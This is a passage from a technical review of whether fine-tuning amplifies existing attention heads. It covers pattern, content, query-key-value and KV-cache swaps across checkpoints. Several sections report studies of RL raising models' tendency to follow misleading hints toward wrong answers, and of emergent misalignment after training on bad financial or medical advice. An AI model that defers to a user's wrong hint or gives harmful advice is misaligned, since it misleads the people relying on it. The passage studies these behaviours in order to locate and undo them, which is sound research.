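Even if multiplying all of the old content by a constant fails, fine-tuning may still have strengthened only the component along $d$. Rescaling that component and leaving the rest of the old content unchanged tests this weaker form of the strict version. The test is fair if the researcher chose $d$ beforehand from the base model, but poor if $d$ came from the difference between the checkpoints, because $d$ is then, by construction, a direction in which something changed.

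#### A large content effect with unchanged weights

In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) ran separate pattern and content patches in Pythia-410M, a small open model. Their prompts contain 200 letters, a mixture of Bs and Cs, followed by 50 As. They measured how much the model's preference between two unrelated words, "various" and "successful", changed when the number of Bs rose from 50 to 150. Neither word is correct. They used this setup to make a controlled change in the input and find the heads that carry its effect.

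Each patch's score measures how closely it reproduced this change. The score equals the fraction of the change that the patch transferred, up to 1, and falls if the patch overshoots. A patch that overshoots by 20% therefore scores 0.8, the same as one that falls short by 20%.

| Arrangement of the letters | Pattern only | Content only |
|---|---|---|
| All Bs first | 0.35 | 0.88 |
| Alternating, then the surplus letter | 0.12 | 0.92 |
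| Random | 0.18 | 0.85 |
| All Cs first | 0.72 | 0.61 |

In three of the four arrangements, the change in what the heads write accounts for most of the effect. The OV matrices are identical in the two runs, so this change comes entirely from the heads' inputs.

Content matters so much here partly because 100 of the 200 positions in the three fixed arrangements hold a different letter in the two prompts. A head that spread its attention evenly over the letters would have the same attention pattern on both prompts, so the whole effect would come from the content. Li and colleagues find that the heads they examined in the alternating and random arrangements do attend broadly.

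Two checkpoints are run on the same tokens, so differences in the input can't shift the content between them. The high scores are therefore weak evidence of how often fine-tuning changes content. They do show that a content swap can work almost perfectly when the head's weights are unchanged. Showing that fine-tuning amplified a particular head also requires copying its OV weights while holding attention patterns fixed.

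### Either one works alone

Sometimes the new attention pattern and the new content may each be enough to produce the amplification. This can happen just because of how one measures behaviour.

Suppose a model picks the hinted option whenever that option's logit exceeds the correct option's. The gap between these logits is −1 in the base model and +3 in the fine-tuned one. Swapping in either the pattern or the content adds 2 to the base model's gap, bringing it to +1, so the model picks the hinted option in both cases. $M$ is 1 for each swap when computed from answers, but 0.5 for each when computed from the logit gap, where the two changes add up. When $M$ is 1 for both swaps on answers, the first step is to repeat the measurement with logits.

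If both swaps still work, later layers are probably saturating: they respond fully to a moderate increase in the head's output and ignore any further increase. Then there may be no answer to the question of which change caused the behaviour, since either would have done. A researcher can still ask which change has more to spare, by swapping in only a fraction $t$ of it. For the pattern this means using

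$$A^{(t)}=(1-t)A^0+tA^1,$$

which is still a valid attention pattern because its weights sum to one. The same mixture works for the content. If 20% of the content shift is enough to change the answer but it takes 90% of the pattern shift, the content shift is the more robust of the two routes.

The strict version of amplification can be true given this result, but that doesn't make it the explanation. A head's content may have doubled, and the doubling may be enough to change the answer, yet undoing it in the fine-tuned model would have no effect because the new attention pattern is also enough to change it.

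The last row of Li and colleagues' results, with all Cs first, comes closest to this case. The pattern scores 0.72 and the content 0.61. These add up to 1.33, so they can't be shares of one effect, and Li and colleagues say that the patches don't give an additive decomposition.

It isn't clear that this row shows two sufficient routes, though. The two scores come from three of the 12 heads that the researchers' search selected for this arrangement. When the search replaced heads' whole outputs, the score was only 0.40 after three heads and 0.76 after all 12. So swapping either the pattern or the content of three heads appears to work better than swapping both. This could happen if the pattern and content changes partly cancel when combined, or if the researchers computed the two sets of scores on different scales. The row also rests on a single pair of prompts. Swapping both parts of the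 same three heads and scoring the result in the same way would settle the matter.

### Only both together work

Since a head multiplies attention by content, two changes that do little separately can do a lot together. For example, suppose fine-tuning raises a head's attention to the user's opinion from 0.1 to 0.6 and the projected content from 1 to 6. Either change alone would raise the product from 0.1 to 0.6, but both together raise it to 3.6.

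| | Base content | New content |
|---|---|---|
| Base pattern | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| New pattern | 0.6 | 3.6 |

Each swap alone produces 0.5 of the total change of 3.5, or about 14%. Someone who ran only the two separate swaps might conclude that the head didn't matter, even though it accounts for the entire change.

Two different explanations fit these numbers. The first is that the head writes six times as strongly from every token, as the strict version requires, but this has little effect until the head also attends to the opinion token. The second is that the head has learned both to attend to the opinion token and to write something new from it, so the two circuits have developed together into a new mechanism.

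Combining the new attention pattern with $\lambda c^0$ distinguishes the two explanations. Under the first, the fit gives $\lambda=6$, the head writes 3.6, and the full effect remains. Under the second, most of what the head writes hasn't changed, so $\lambda$ is near 1, the head writes about 0.6, and the effect disappears. Even if the effect remains, one should still fit the attention scores, because the broad version of the amplification claim covers both where the head attends and what it writes.

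A later layer that responds only when the head's output passes a certain level can produce the same result. A small interaction in the head's output along $d$ and a large one in the behaviour would be evidence for this.

### Neither works, even together

Transplanting both parts is the same as transplanting the heads' whole output. If this has no effect in the base model, changes in these heads alone can't explain the new behaviour.

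The change may be spread over more heads than the swap included. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, Qwen-3 4B has two heads that select the answer to the factual questions. Restoring the whole output of one head raised the probability of the right answer by 28 points, and restoring that of the other raised it by 36. Restoring both raised it by 80 points, well above the sum of 64. Swapping one head at a time would have understated their combined importance, and in a model with more such heads it could miss them altogether.

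The change may also be in the MLPs, which a swap of attention heads does not replace. Transplanting the MLP outputs in the same layers tests this.

The later layers may instead have changed how they respond to the head. The head then writes exactly what it wrote before, but its signal has more influence on the answer. This is easy to mistake for a stronger head, because disabling the head does more damage in the fine-tuned model than in the base model. One can test for this by adding the same amount of $d$ to the residual stream of both models, just after the head's layer, and comparing how far the answer moves. If the fine-tuned model responds more, its later layers have become more sensitive, and the strict version is false for this head. The wide version might still be true, since an old signal now has more effect, but it would describe a change in the later layers.

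If putting the fine-tuned heads into the base model has no effect, it also helps to run the swap in reverse. If restoring the base heads in the fine-tuned model undoes the behaviour, the behaviour needs both the new heads and some other change. If this has no effect either, the heads are probably irrelevant to what fine-tuning changed, unless other heads are compensating.

### Can the amplification reading be wrong?

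A claim of amplification means little if every possible result of the swap can be counted as confirming it. If amplification includes both attending more and writing more strongly, the first four results in the table can all be counted as confirmation. If it also includes greater sensitivity in later layers, so can the fifth.

The objection is right about the loose way people use the word. A head's content passes through a value vector that typically has 64 or 128 entries, so everything the head can write lies in a space with at most that many dimensions. The content of a few hundred ordinary tokens will usually span this space. Unless fine-tuning changed which space the output matrix writes into, any new content is therefore some combination of things the base head already wrote. We learn almost nothing from the claim that "the head only recombines existing directions", because it is nearly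 always true.

What makes a version testable is how little it is allowed to adjust. The strict version gets one number per head, $\lambda$, taken from the content vectors. It is wrong about a head if any of the following holds:

- The new content has no effect, with either the old or the new pattern.
- The new content has an effect, but $\lambda$ times the old content doesn't reproduce it.
- The fitted $\lambda$ is 1 or less.

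The claim that fine-tuning amplified the head itself also fails if the change came from earlier layers, in which case copying the OV weights has no effect.

The wide version can be tested only if it limits how each head may change. A reasonable limit would be three adjustable numbers per head, for the strength of its content, the sharpness of its attention, and the amount of attention it gives to the sink. The researcher fits these numbers to the head's recorded content and attention scores on some prompts, applies them to the base model, and measures its behaviour on other prompts. If the adjusted base model behaves like the fine-tuned one, "existing material, used more" is a fair description. If it doesn't, but swapping in the fine-tuned model's actual attention patterns and content does reproduce the behaviour, then fine-tuning changed something that the three numbers can't express, and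 the wide version is false for those heads.

This is stricter than many people who talk about amplification would like. It would exclude the redirected head, which writes old content from tokens it used to ignore, and we think it should. Evidence that the behaviour depends on heads that did nothing for it in the base model would also count against the wide version. Some of the extra heads in Prakash and colleagues' arithmetic-tuned models might be heads of this kind.

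#### Did the base model already have it?

Another way to test the wide version is to leave the weights alone and see whether some modest change to the hidden state makes the base model do what the fine-tuned model does. This test is informative because it can fail. An experiment in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* shows this well, although it compares models trained in two different ways rather than a base model with its fine-tuned version.

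The researchers trained five pairs of small looped models to follow eight links in a graph. The models in each pair started from the same weights and saw the same inputs, but one learned only from the final answer, while the other also had to get each intermediate step right. They then froze both models and trained a small adjustment to the hidden state, meant to make the next pass through the layers advance by one or two links. The adjustment acts on each token separately, so the frozen layers have to do any looking up in the graph.

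| Training | Advances one link | Advances two links |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 66.5% | 50.5% |
| Every step | 100% | 13.2% |

The models trained on every step could advance by one link perfectly but mostly couldn't be steered to advance by two. The other models were better at advancing by two links in all five pairs. The researchers conclude that the adjustment selects among computations the model has already learned.

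The contrast was bigger between two versions of Ouro on a task that involves deleting pairs of opposite words from a list. Without help, both versions scored zero when the task required five to eight deletions. With a trained adjustment, the version trained on final answers reached 98.0%, and the version trained on every step reached 7.8%. Their unaided scores therefore didn't indicate which version was close to having the ability.

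If a small adjustment to a base model produced a high score, that would support the wide version, since the frozen layers must be supplying most of the computation. The adjustment has to be small because one with enough trainable parameters could start to supply the missing ability itself. The one in the graph experiment had about 25,000. A low score would be weaker evidence against the wide version, because a different kind of adjustment might have succeeded.

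## What have swaps between post-training checkpoints found?

Most of the swaps described so far compared two prompts in one model, but Gupta and colleagues swapped attention patterns between two checkpoints, one from just before a model's reinforcement learning stage and one from just after it. They ran the swap in both directions. They know of no earlier study that swapped attention between successive post-training checkpoints to explain a change in behaviour.

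### The task and the heads

The model is asked a multiple-choice question that it answers correctly, then the same question with a hint (the paper calls it a cue) towards a wrong option, such as "I think the answer is B." Other hints include a fake earlier answer attributed to the model, an irrelevant fact about a wrong option, and an example in the prompt that gives the same question a wrong label. The hint's effect is how much it raises the probability of the wrong option.

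These hints act largely through the same heads. In Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, the researchers left out one type of hint when choosing eight heads, then tested the heads on that type. Resetting the heads' outputs to their values without the hint reversed 60% to 98% of the answers that the hint had changed.

Gupta and colleagues sort the important heads into readers and writers. A reader is a head whose strongest attention from the last prompt position most often falls on the hinted option's letter. A writer mostly attends elsewhere, but resetting its output reverses many of the changed answers. There is only weak evidence that readers pick up the hint and pass it to writers, as the names suggest. The researchers tested this path only in Gemma-2-2b, where resetting three readers reversed 17 of 76 changed answers, but only 1 when the writers' outputs stayed fixed. Resetting three random heads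 from the same layers gave a similar drop, from 10 reversed answers to 3.

The letter appears in the option labels as well as in the hint, so a reader may also attend to it because the model is about to choose it. On prompts without a hint, the readers attended most strongly to a given wrong letter 22% to 47% of the time when the model chose that letter, and 4% of the time when it answered correctly.

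### From DPO to RL

The swaps use Tulu-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B, which both have a public checkpoint from each stage. In both, the last stage is RL that rewards answers a program can check. The researchers ran 13 comparisons of this stage across five models from the two families. The hint's effect grew in 12 of them, and 11 of the increases were significant after correction for multiple tests. In the other comparison, on Tulu-3-70B, the effect stayed the same, but RL had changed that model's weights only 1/45 as much as Tulu-3-8B's.

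RL raised the hint's effect only slightly, by about 7 percentage points in both Tulu-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B on the main set of graded hints. Lower confidence doesn't seem to explain the increase, since no change in the models' confidence on the questions without hints was statistically significant after the correction. Meta's own instruction-tuned model starts from the same base as Tulu-3-8B but uses a different post-training recipe, and the hint's effect on it was 15 to 16 points lower than on Tulu's final checkpoint.

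### Swapping the attention patterns of six layers

Gupta and colleagues swapped the attention patterns of every head at every position in the six layers just below the lowest layer that contains a reader (layers 10 to 15 in Tulu and 12 to 17 in OLMo). They computed everything else with the recipient's own weights. They tested this on 57 questions for Tulu and 54 for OLMo, none of which were used for calibration.

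The table gives the transferred fraction $M$. The first number in each cell is for the RL checkpoint with DPO patterns, and the second is for the DPO checkpoint with RL patterns.

| Layers whose patterns were swapped | Tulu-3-8B | OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Six middle layers | 0.72, 0.73 | 0.61, 0.62 |
| Three layers containing readers | −0.29, −0.27 | 0.53, 0.52 |
| Layer containing the main writer | 0.68, 0.64 | no separate layer |
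| Six middle layers and the writer layer | 0.88, 0.89 | no separate layer |

In the six middle layers, the gap between the two directions is only about −0.01 in both models. This gap is the interaction between the new patterns and everything else that RL changed. The estimate is rough because there are so few questions, but it suggests that the new patterns work about equally well with or without the other changes.

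Swapping in the donor's attention patterns at the reader layers has opposite effects in the two models. In OLMo, it moves behaviour about halfway to the donor's. In Tulu, it moves behaviour away from the donor's. The RL checkpoint followed hints more when it had the older DPO patterns in these layers. Yet RL had made Tulu's readers attend to the hinted letter more often, by about 5 percentage points on the graded hints, so anyone comparing attention maps would probably have concluded that the readers caused the increase in hint following. OLMo may differ because its strongest head is both a reader and a writer, so swapping its reader layers also swaps its main writer.

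### The controls that failed and those that passed

For the first round of controls, the researchers had required the six middle layers to move behaviour more than twice as far as any control set without middle or reader layers. The swap failed this test in Tulu because two random control sets included layer 17, which contains the main writer, and moved behaviour by 0.63 to 0.74 of the difference. Ten control sets without middle, reader or writer layers moved it by between −0.29 and 0.14 of the difference.

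The second round used 20 new random sets of six layers for each model, excluding the middle, reader and writer layers. All 80 results (20 sets in each of two models, in two directions) were below 0.3 in absolute value.

The second round supports a weaker claim than the first was meant to test. It shows that swapping patterns in six arbitrary layers doesn't produce the effect. It doesn't show that the six middle layers are uniquely important, since swapping patterns in layer 17 alone has nearly as large an effect in Tulu. The researchers also identified layer 17 as important using the same questions on which they measured its effect.

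The middle layers may affect $M$ largely by changing where layer 17 attends. Once layer 17 has the donor's patterns, swapping the middle layers' patterns as well raises $M$ by only 0.20 to 0.25, whereas swapping them alone moves it by more than 0.7. The middle layers could have this effect even if RL never altered layer 17's own matrices. One could test this by swapping the middle layers' patterns while holding layer 17's patterns at the recipient's values. If most of the effect disappeared, layer 17's attention would be the main route.

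The swap also worked on two held-out types of hint in three of the four combinations of model and hint type, with $M$ between 0.48 and 0.78. The fourth combination had no measurable difference to transfer. One Tulu control reached 0.47 and broke another rule set in advance, so the researchers set a looser rule and ran eight controls per model. In those runs, 45 of the 48 results stayed below 0.3. All the rules come from the researchers' own project log, which has no external timestamps. The paper lists 13 rules that its results did not meet.

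### Queries, keys and values

Gupta and colleagues also swapped queries, keys and values separately in the six middle layers. The value swap left the recipient's attention patterns in place.

| Taken from the donor | Tulu-3-8B | OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 0.50, 0.46 | 0.57, 0.54 |
| Keys | 0.45, 0.35 | 0.22, 0.24 |
| Queries and keys (the pattern swap) | 0.72, 0.73 | 0.61, 0.62 |
| Values | 0.38, 0.33 | 0.21, 0.28 |

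In OLMo, swapping the queries alone has almost as much effect as swapping the whole attention pattern. In Tulu, swapping either the queries or the keys has an effect, and the two separate effects add up to more than the effect of swapping both, so they partly overlap.

The value row bears most directly on the strict version of amplification, in which a head writes its old content more strongly. The researchers predicted that values would move less than 0.3 of the difference, which held in OLMo but not in Tulu. RL therefore seems to have changed both where these layers attend and what they pass on, at least in Tulu. In the two models, the attention pattern moved roughly two to three times as much as the values.

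Nobody has tested whether the new values are a rescaling of the old ones. The swap also leaves out any change in the output matrices, so it may miss part of the change in what the heads write. The researchers don't report a run with the donor's patterns and values together, which would show how much attention in these six layers can explain of the difference.

A follow-up experiment suggests that the change in Tulu's queries is simple. The researchers used the calibration questions to compute the average difference between the DPO and RL queries at the last position, giving one vector per layer. Shifting the queries by these vectors on other questions moved 0.51 and 0.50 of the difference, as much as the full query swap. In OLMo, the same method moved only 0.23 and 0.24, less than half as much as the full swap. Random shifts of the same length had almost no effect in either model.

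If the fixed shift is $\delta$, it changes a token's attention score by

$$\Delta s_j=\frac{\delta\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}.$$

This makes certain keys attract more attention regardless of the original query. It differs from sharpening, which multiplies the scores a head already gives. The shift could strengthen an existing preference or introduce a new one. To tell which, one would have to fit the new attention scores to the old ones, as the wide version of amplification requires.

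### Turning up attention to the hint

The researchers also tried to reproduce the RL stage's effect by adjusting a single number, a factor that multiplied the attention weights on the hint before the softmax renormalized them. They chose the factor that made the readers attend to the hinted letter as often as in the other checkpoint.

Doing this in the six middle layers moved 0.97 and 0.99 of the difference in Tulu, and 0.75 and 0.92 in OLMo. Doing it only at the three reader heads moved nothing towards the donor in Tulu, even though their attention changed as intended. In the larger of two OLMo runs, it moved 0.36 and 0.37 of the difference.

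The base models respond to the same adjustment. With plain-text prompts, Gupta and colleagues scaled the middle layers' attention to the hint from zero to four times its normal strength. The hint's effect rose from 0.05 to 0.23 in Llama-3.1-8B, the base of Tulu, and from 0.02 to 0.32 in OLMo's base model, with a slight dip at the highest setting. So these layers could already increase hint-following before post-training, which supports the wide version of amplification.

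But the researchers chose the factor to match the readers' attention, which partly reflects the answer the model is about to give. Matching that attention therefore comes close to matching the behaviour itself. The researchers also had to specify which tokens made up the hint. The experiment shows that more attention to the hint could produce the RL checkpoint's behaviour, but not that RL works this way. In OLMo, the readers' total attention to the hint's text fell slightly during RL, even though the model followed hints more.

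### Copying weights from the base model

To test an earlier stage of training, Gupta and colleagues copied the base model's query and output matrices into Tulu-3-8B's SFT checkpoint for three reader heads and three writer heads. They used 400 questions where Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had followed a wrong hint. The SFT checkpoint chose the hinted option on 80% of them before the copy and 81% to 82% afterwards, including in runs that copied one whole attention layer. Copying the heads' shared key and value matrices also made little difference. In a similar test, the tuned version of Gemma-2-2b chose the hinted option 100% of the time before the copy and 95% to 99% afterwards.

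These copies move the query and output matrices together, so they don't separate the QK and OV circuits. If a copy had changed behaviour, we couldn't have told which matrix was responsible. The lack of an effect is more informative, because it suggests that neither matrix's change matters much, unless the two changes cancel out. Copying the complete circuits, including the key and value matrices, might still have an effect.

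The positive control suggests that the important change reaches the heads through their inputs. When the researchers copied the SFT checkpoint's first 12 layers into the base model, the model chose the hinted option 90% of the time, up from 21%. Its accuracy without hints rose from 3% to 72%, close to the SFT checkpoint's 74%. The readers and writers are all in later layers, so they still had their pretrained matrices. With suitable inputs, the pretrained heads and the layers around them were enough to make the model follow hints.

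Changing the prompt without any new training has part of this effect. Adding eight ordinary dialogue turns before the question made the base model switch to the hinted option on 19 of 41 questions. The same text without the user and assistant roles did not make it switch on any of them. In a larger test of the dialogue turns, resetting the outputs of three readers and three writers undid 53% of the changed answers.

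Fine-tuning the base model on about 200 generic assistant examples without hints also raised its rate of choosing the hinted option, to between 86% and 94%. This was at or above the rate of the full SFT checkpoint, which was trained on 939,000 examples. Eight heads that the researchers had identified in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct accounted for 54% to 73% of the changed answers.

Together, these results make it likely that most of the change between the base and SFT models is inherited. They support the idea that SFT uses heads the base model already had, and count against the claim that SFT amplified the heads' own circuits, at least for the query and output matrices.

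The weight copies don't show whether the same is true of RL, because they compare base models with tuned ones, while the pattern swap compares DPO with RL. SFT could work mainly by changing early layers, and RL by changing the QK matrices of middle layers. Copying QK weights between the DPO and RL checkpoints would test this, but the researchers report only swaps of recorded activations between them.

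### Replacing the keys and values of the prompt

Other researchers have swapped keys and values together to study emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad financial advice, also gives harmful answers to unrelated questions. When a transformer generates text, it caches the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. In a standard transformer, earlier tokens can influence later ones only through these keys and values.

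Zhao, Wu and colleagues, in *The Piggyback Hypothesis of Generalization*, trained models on bad financial advice, then replaced the cached keys and values for the prefix (the fixed text before the user's question) with those from the original model at every layer. A judge model rated the answers' alignment on a scale up to 100. On general questions, the swap raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 40.8 to 90.4 and Qwen2.5-7B's from 39.7 to 86.5. Replacing the same number of tokens in the question gave smaller and less consistent gains.

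The swap even improved Llama's answers to financial questions, from 22.8 to 70.0, so the behaviour it had learned in training also depended on the prefix. The effect held for training sets of 50 to 5,000 examples and in two small models with all their weights trained. It also occurs with training unrelated to misalignment. A Llama model trained to answer factual questions with a single name or term averaged 17 words on general questions. With the original prefix cache, its answers to general questions averaged 253 words, while its answers to factual questions stayed at about 2 words.

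Qwen3-8B was an exception. Replacing its prefix cache didn't help, but replacing the cache for the template tokens after the question did. The replacement keys and values were ones the original model had computed for an empty question. Unlike the other models, Qwen3-8B has no default system prompt. Zhao and colleagues speculate that its developers used varied system prompts in post-training, which would have made any fixed prefix a less reliable signal.

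This swap goes only from the original model to the fine-tuned one, so it shows that the fine-tuned model needs its altered prefix, but not that the prefix is enough. In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) ran the swap in both directions on 12 tasks in three models. For one task, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to always answer in German. When the original model received the fine-tuned model's cache for all but the last prompt token, it answered English questions in German 78% to 97% of the time, across LoRA learning rates from $10^{-6}$ to $2\cdot10^{-4}$.

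Misalignment transferred less often in absolute terms, but it was also rare in the fine-tuned models. After training on bad medical advice, Qwen2.5 gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time. The original model never gave them with its own cache, but gave them 4.8% of the time when it received the fine-tuned model's cache for the whole text, including the answer as it was generated. Skills such as extracting records in an exact format and parsing sentences mostly didn't transfer.

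The successful transfers support the wide version, because the original model's weights produced the new behaviour once it had the altered cache. This is hardly surprising for German, which the model could already write if asked. The failures show that a standard fine-tune's cache isn't enough for these skills, but they don't show whether the fine-tuned weights needed during generation implement something new or strengthen something old.

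Whether the fine-tuned model needs its own cache also depends on the learning rate. When the German model was trained at the standard rate of $10^{-5}$, it stopped answering in German if given the original model's cache. When it was trained at ten times that rate, it still answered in German 64% of the time with the original cache, and at twenty times the rate, 86%. So where a behaviour appears to reside can depend on how strongly the model was trained as well as on what it learned.

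Loos and Eberle also extended the swapped cache one token at a time and found that a few tokens, mostly in the system prompt and chat template, accounted for most of the change. In Qwen3.5-4B, which has no system prompt, nearly all of the change in the conventions and dispositions they tested came from template tokens after the question. This fits what Zhao and colleagues found in Qwen3-8B. (Most layers of Qwen3.5-4B store a running summary instead of separate keys and values, so the swap there is less comparable.)

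### Keys or values?

Cache swaps can show which tokens carry a change, and whether it depends on how the model processed the prompt or on its weights during generation. They can't separate a change in where heads attend from a change in what they write, because they replace both a token's key, which affects how much attention it receives, and its value, which affects what a head writes from it.

A joint swap of keys and values can produce the same result whether training changed only the keys or only the values. Suppose a misaligned model's head gives the prefix half of its attention and the prefix's projected content along a harmful direction is 4, so the head writes 2 along that direction. If training changed only the keys, and the original keys would attract 0.05 of the attention, the swap reduces the output to $0.05\times4=0.2$. If training changed only the values, and the original content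 was 0.4, the swap reduces the output to $0.5\times0.4=0.2$.

The prefix also contains the first token of the text, which is often an attention sink. Changing its key can alter how much attention is left for every other token, and even a slight change to its value can affect many heads because they give it so much attention. Replacing the prefix cache could therefore plausibly have a large effect through the token's key or its value.

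Swapping hidden states instead of cached keys and values makes it even harder to separate changes in where heads attend from changes in what they write. *BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) studies a model in which misalignment returned despite training designed to prevent it. Replacing the hidden states of the prompt's tokens with the base model's, one layer at a time, gave what the paper calls "weak but consistent evidence" that the prompt's representations matter. But those hidden states supply the keys, the values and the MLPs' inputs, so any of these could be responsible.

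Loos and Eberle report that Lin and colleagues (2026) compared the separate effects of keys and values when they reused a base model's cache in its instruction-tuned version. Most of the models became more harmful, and the values mattered more than the keys.

This need not conflict with the results for Tulu and OLMo, where attention patterns mattered more than values. A cache contains no queries, so comparing its keys with its values leaves out part of what determines the attention pattern. In Gupta and colleagues' OLMo experiment, the keys alone moved 0.22 and 0.24 of the difference, and the values 0.21 and 0.28. Most of the attention pattern's effect came from the queries, so swapping only keys and values would have given little evidence that the pattern mattered more.

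## Does the evidence for strengthened heads show which part was strengthened?

The studies people cite most often as evidence of amplification don't separate where heads attend from what they write. They remove or transplant a head's whole output, or they intervene on the residual stream after the heads have written to it. These experiments can show that a head matters more after fine-tuning, but the reason could be where it attends, what it writes or the inputs it receives. Some results still narrow the possibilities because of where in the model the researchers intervened.

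### Entity tracking in Llama-7B

The best-known case is the box task of Prakash and colleagues. A prompt lists the contents of seven boxes (for example, "The apple is in Box F") and ends with "Box F contains the". Llama-7B names the right object 66% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing. Vicuna-7B, a version tuned on user conversations, scores 67%. Goat-7B and FLoat-7B, both tuned on arithmetic, score 82%.

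In Llama-7B, four groups of heads do most of the work:

1. Five Structure Readers, at the first mention of the box in question, attend to the phrase around it.
2. Twenty Position Detectors, at the second mention, pick up the object's place in the list.
3. Seven Position Transmitters carry that place to the last token.
4. Forty Value Fetchers, also at the last token, use it to attend to the right object and copy its name.

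With every other head held at its average output, these 72 heads keep all of Llama's accuracy and 88% to 97% of the fine-tuned models' accuracy.

To find out which step had improved, Prakash and colleagues introduced cross-model activation patching. They ran a fine-tuned model and Llama-7B on the same prompt, then replaced the outputs of one group of heads in Llama with the outputs of the same heads in the fine-tuned model. Replacing the Value Fetchers' outputs alone raised Llama's performance to the level of Goat or FLoat. Replacing the Position Transmitters' outputs helped less, but still substantially.

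The paper describes the improvement in the Value Fetchers in two ways. One is that they got better at using position to find the object, which would be a change in attention. The other is that their output contains "an enhanced representation of the correct object", which sounds like a change in content. The patching result fits either description, because a head's whole output depends on both where it attends and what it writes.

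A pattern swap and a content swap from Goat into Llama's Value Fetchers would have separated changes in where these heads attend from changes in what they write. The pattern swap should repair Llama's failure if it happens because the heads attend to the wrong object, and the content swap should repair it if they attend to the right object but write its name too weakly.

The patch doesn't show that fine-tuning changed the Value Fetchers at all. These heads write almost directly to the logits, so their outputs in the fine-tuned model already contain that model's answer. The patch would therefore succeed even if the heads' own matrices were identical in both models.

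The weaker effect, from the Position Transmitters, is more informative about attention. These heads write only at the last token, and a later token can't influence an earlier one. Patching them can therefore change the Value Fetchers' queries, and so where they attend, but not what they would write from the objects, which come earlier in the prompt. If the gain passes through the Value Fetchers, as the circuit suggests, Llama does better because its own heads attend differently, while what they would write from each object stays the same.

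That would be an inherited pattern shift, at least for part of the gain. The gain could also pass through MLPs at the last token. Repeating the patch with the Value Fetchers' attention patterns frozen would settle this, because if the gain depends on where those heads attend, most of it should disappear.

### Following the prompt over memory

Gupta and Gupta (2026) tested reuse across several training methods in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*. They examined what a model does when a statement in the prompt contradicts a fact it remembers. They trained nine versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct: three with SFT, one with DPO, and five with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an RL method that scores several answers to each question relative to one another.

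The starting model followed the prompt in 55.8% of the answers that clearly took one side. The GRPO versions reached at most 59.5%, SFT on conflicting examples reached 62.0%, and DPO reached 64.6%. On a second dataset, which supplied the DPO training examples, DPO raised the rate from 58.6% to 96.4%.

Before any training, Gupta and Gupta computed a "grounding direction" in the starting model. They took the average residual stream at the last position in layer 21 of 28 on questions where the model followed the prompt, and subtracted the average on questions where it followed its memory. They then ran three tests.

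- **Heads.** They disabled each of the model's 336 heads in turn and listed the eight that mattered most for the conflict. In each trained version they tested, the new list shared seven or all eight heads with the old one. A task that only required remembering facts shared none.
- **Subtraction.** With the direction subtracted, the DPO version followed the prompt on 42.5% of questions, compared with 70.1% when they subtracted a random direction of the same length. For SFT on conflicting examples, the figures were 26.7% and 67.2%.
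- **Addition.** On 137 questions, the starting model followed the prompt 46.7% of the time and the DPO version 75.9%. Adding the direction to the starting model raised its rate to 56.9%, or 35% of DPO's gain. A larger dose recovered 40% but changed the model's other predictions more than the researchers' limit allowed.

Neither these tests nor any other experiment in the paper separates where a head attends from what it writes. Disabling a head removes both. The overlap for the GRPO versions is also weaker evidence than it looks, because those versions hardly improved and so left little change to explain.

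The addition test adds a vector at layer 21, but seven of the eight important heads are in earlier layers, so the test can't change where those seven attend or what they write, at least until the model has produced the first token of its answer. The test imitates a stronger signal arriving from earlier layers. Its partial success is evidence that later layers in the starting model already use the direction in the right way, as the amplification reading requires, but it doesn't show how training strengthened the signal.

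The direction's stability doesn't show which part was strengthened either. After 160 of 800 DPO steps, the rate on the second dataset had risen from 57.7% to 93.2%, while the direction recomputed from the trained model still had a cosine similarity of 0.97 or more with the original. A head that writes mainly from the prompt's answer would keep writing in the same direction whether training had doubled its attention to that answer or doubled what it writes for a given amount of attention.

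The subtraction result also overstates the loss of grounding, because some of the apparent loss comes from the model giving fewer definite answers. Subtracting the direction from the DPO version left 41% of its answers without a clear choice between prompt and memory, compared with 27% when a random direction was subtracted.

Gupta and Gupta qualify the term "pre-existing" because the starting checkpoint had already been instruction-tuned, and the direction and the heads may come partly from that earlier training. They also acknowledge that finding one stable direction and one stable set of heads doesn't rule out new computation elsewhere.

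An easy extension of this experiment would be to swap the attention patterns of the seven earlier heads between the starting model and the DPO version, then swap their content, and measure how far each swap moves the residual stream along the existing direction at layer 21. This would start to test the strict version of amplification, since the original result supports the wide version.

### Seventeen heads and bad medical advice

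One researcher describes another cross-model patch in an informal forum post. The model was a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that other researchers had trained to give bad medical advice. The researcher searched 784 heads and 224 MLP slices and selected 17 heads in layers 12 to 19. Replacing these heads' outputs with the original model's outputs on the same prompt raised the number of safe answers to 36 medical questions from 3 to 27, compared with 30 for the original model. A language model graded the answers without being told which model had produced them.

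A similar patch of 14 components in a Llama model raised the number of safe answers from 3 to 19 out of 30, compared with 24 for the original model. The evidence is still thin, because it comes from one post with one training run per model, and the Qwen patch also shifted scores on unrelated science questions. The researcher didn't run the reverse patch, from the bad model into the original, so we don't know whether the 17 heads are enough to produce the bad advice.

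As in the entity-tracking study, the patch replaced whole outputs. There is also a particular reason to doubt that training strengthened these heads. According to the post, the training worked by adding a small correction to MLP weights. If nothing else changed, the 17 heads have identical matrices in both models, and the patch works by undoing a change they inherited. (The post also ranks heads by how much training changed them, which doesn't fit this description, so one would need to inspect the weights.)

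### The case for new circuits

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) object in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* that earlier studies picked cases where amplification was likely. Some chose tasks that the base model already did well. Others, including Prakash and colleagues, studied models tuned on general data instead of data for the task. If a model can already do a task, it isn't surprising that training preserves how the model does it.

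Wang and colleagues therefore trained models on arithmetic that the models did badly at first. The table shows accuracy before and after training with LoRA at rank 32.

| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction up to 100 | 46.9% | 97.4% |
| Addition and subtraction up to 300 | 18.3% | 80.5% |
| Addition and subtraction up to 500 | 9.9% | 69.7% |
| Continuing a number sequence | 15.7% | 92.7% |
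| Least common multiple | 18.8% | 92.8% |
| Two-step calculations | 0.9% | 64.7% |
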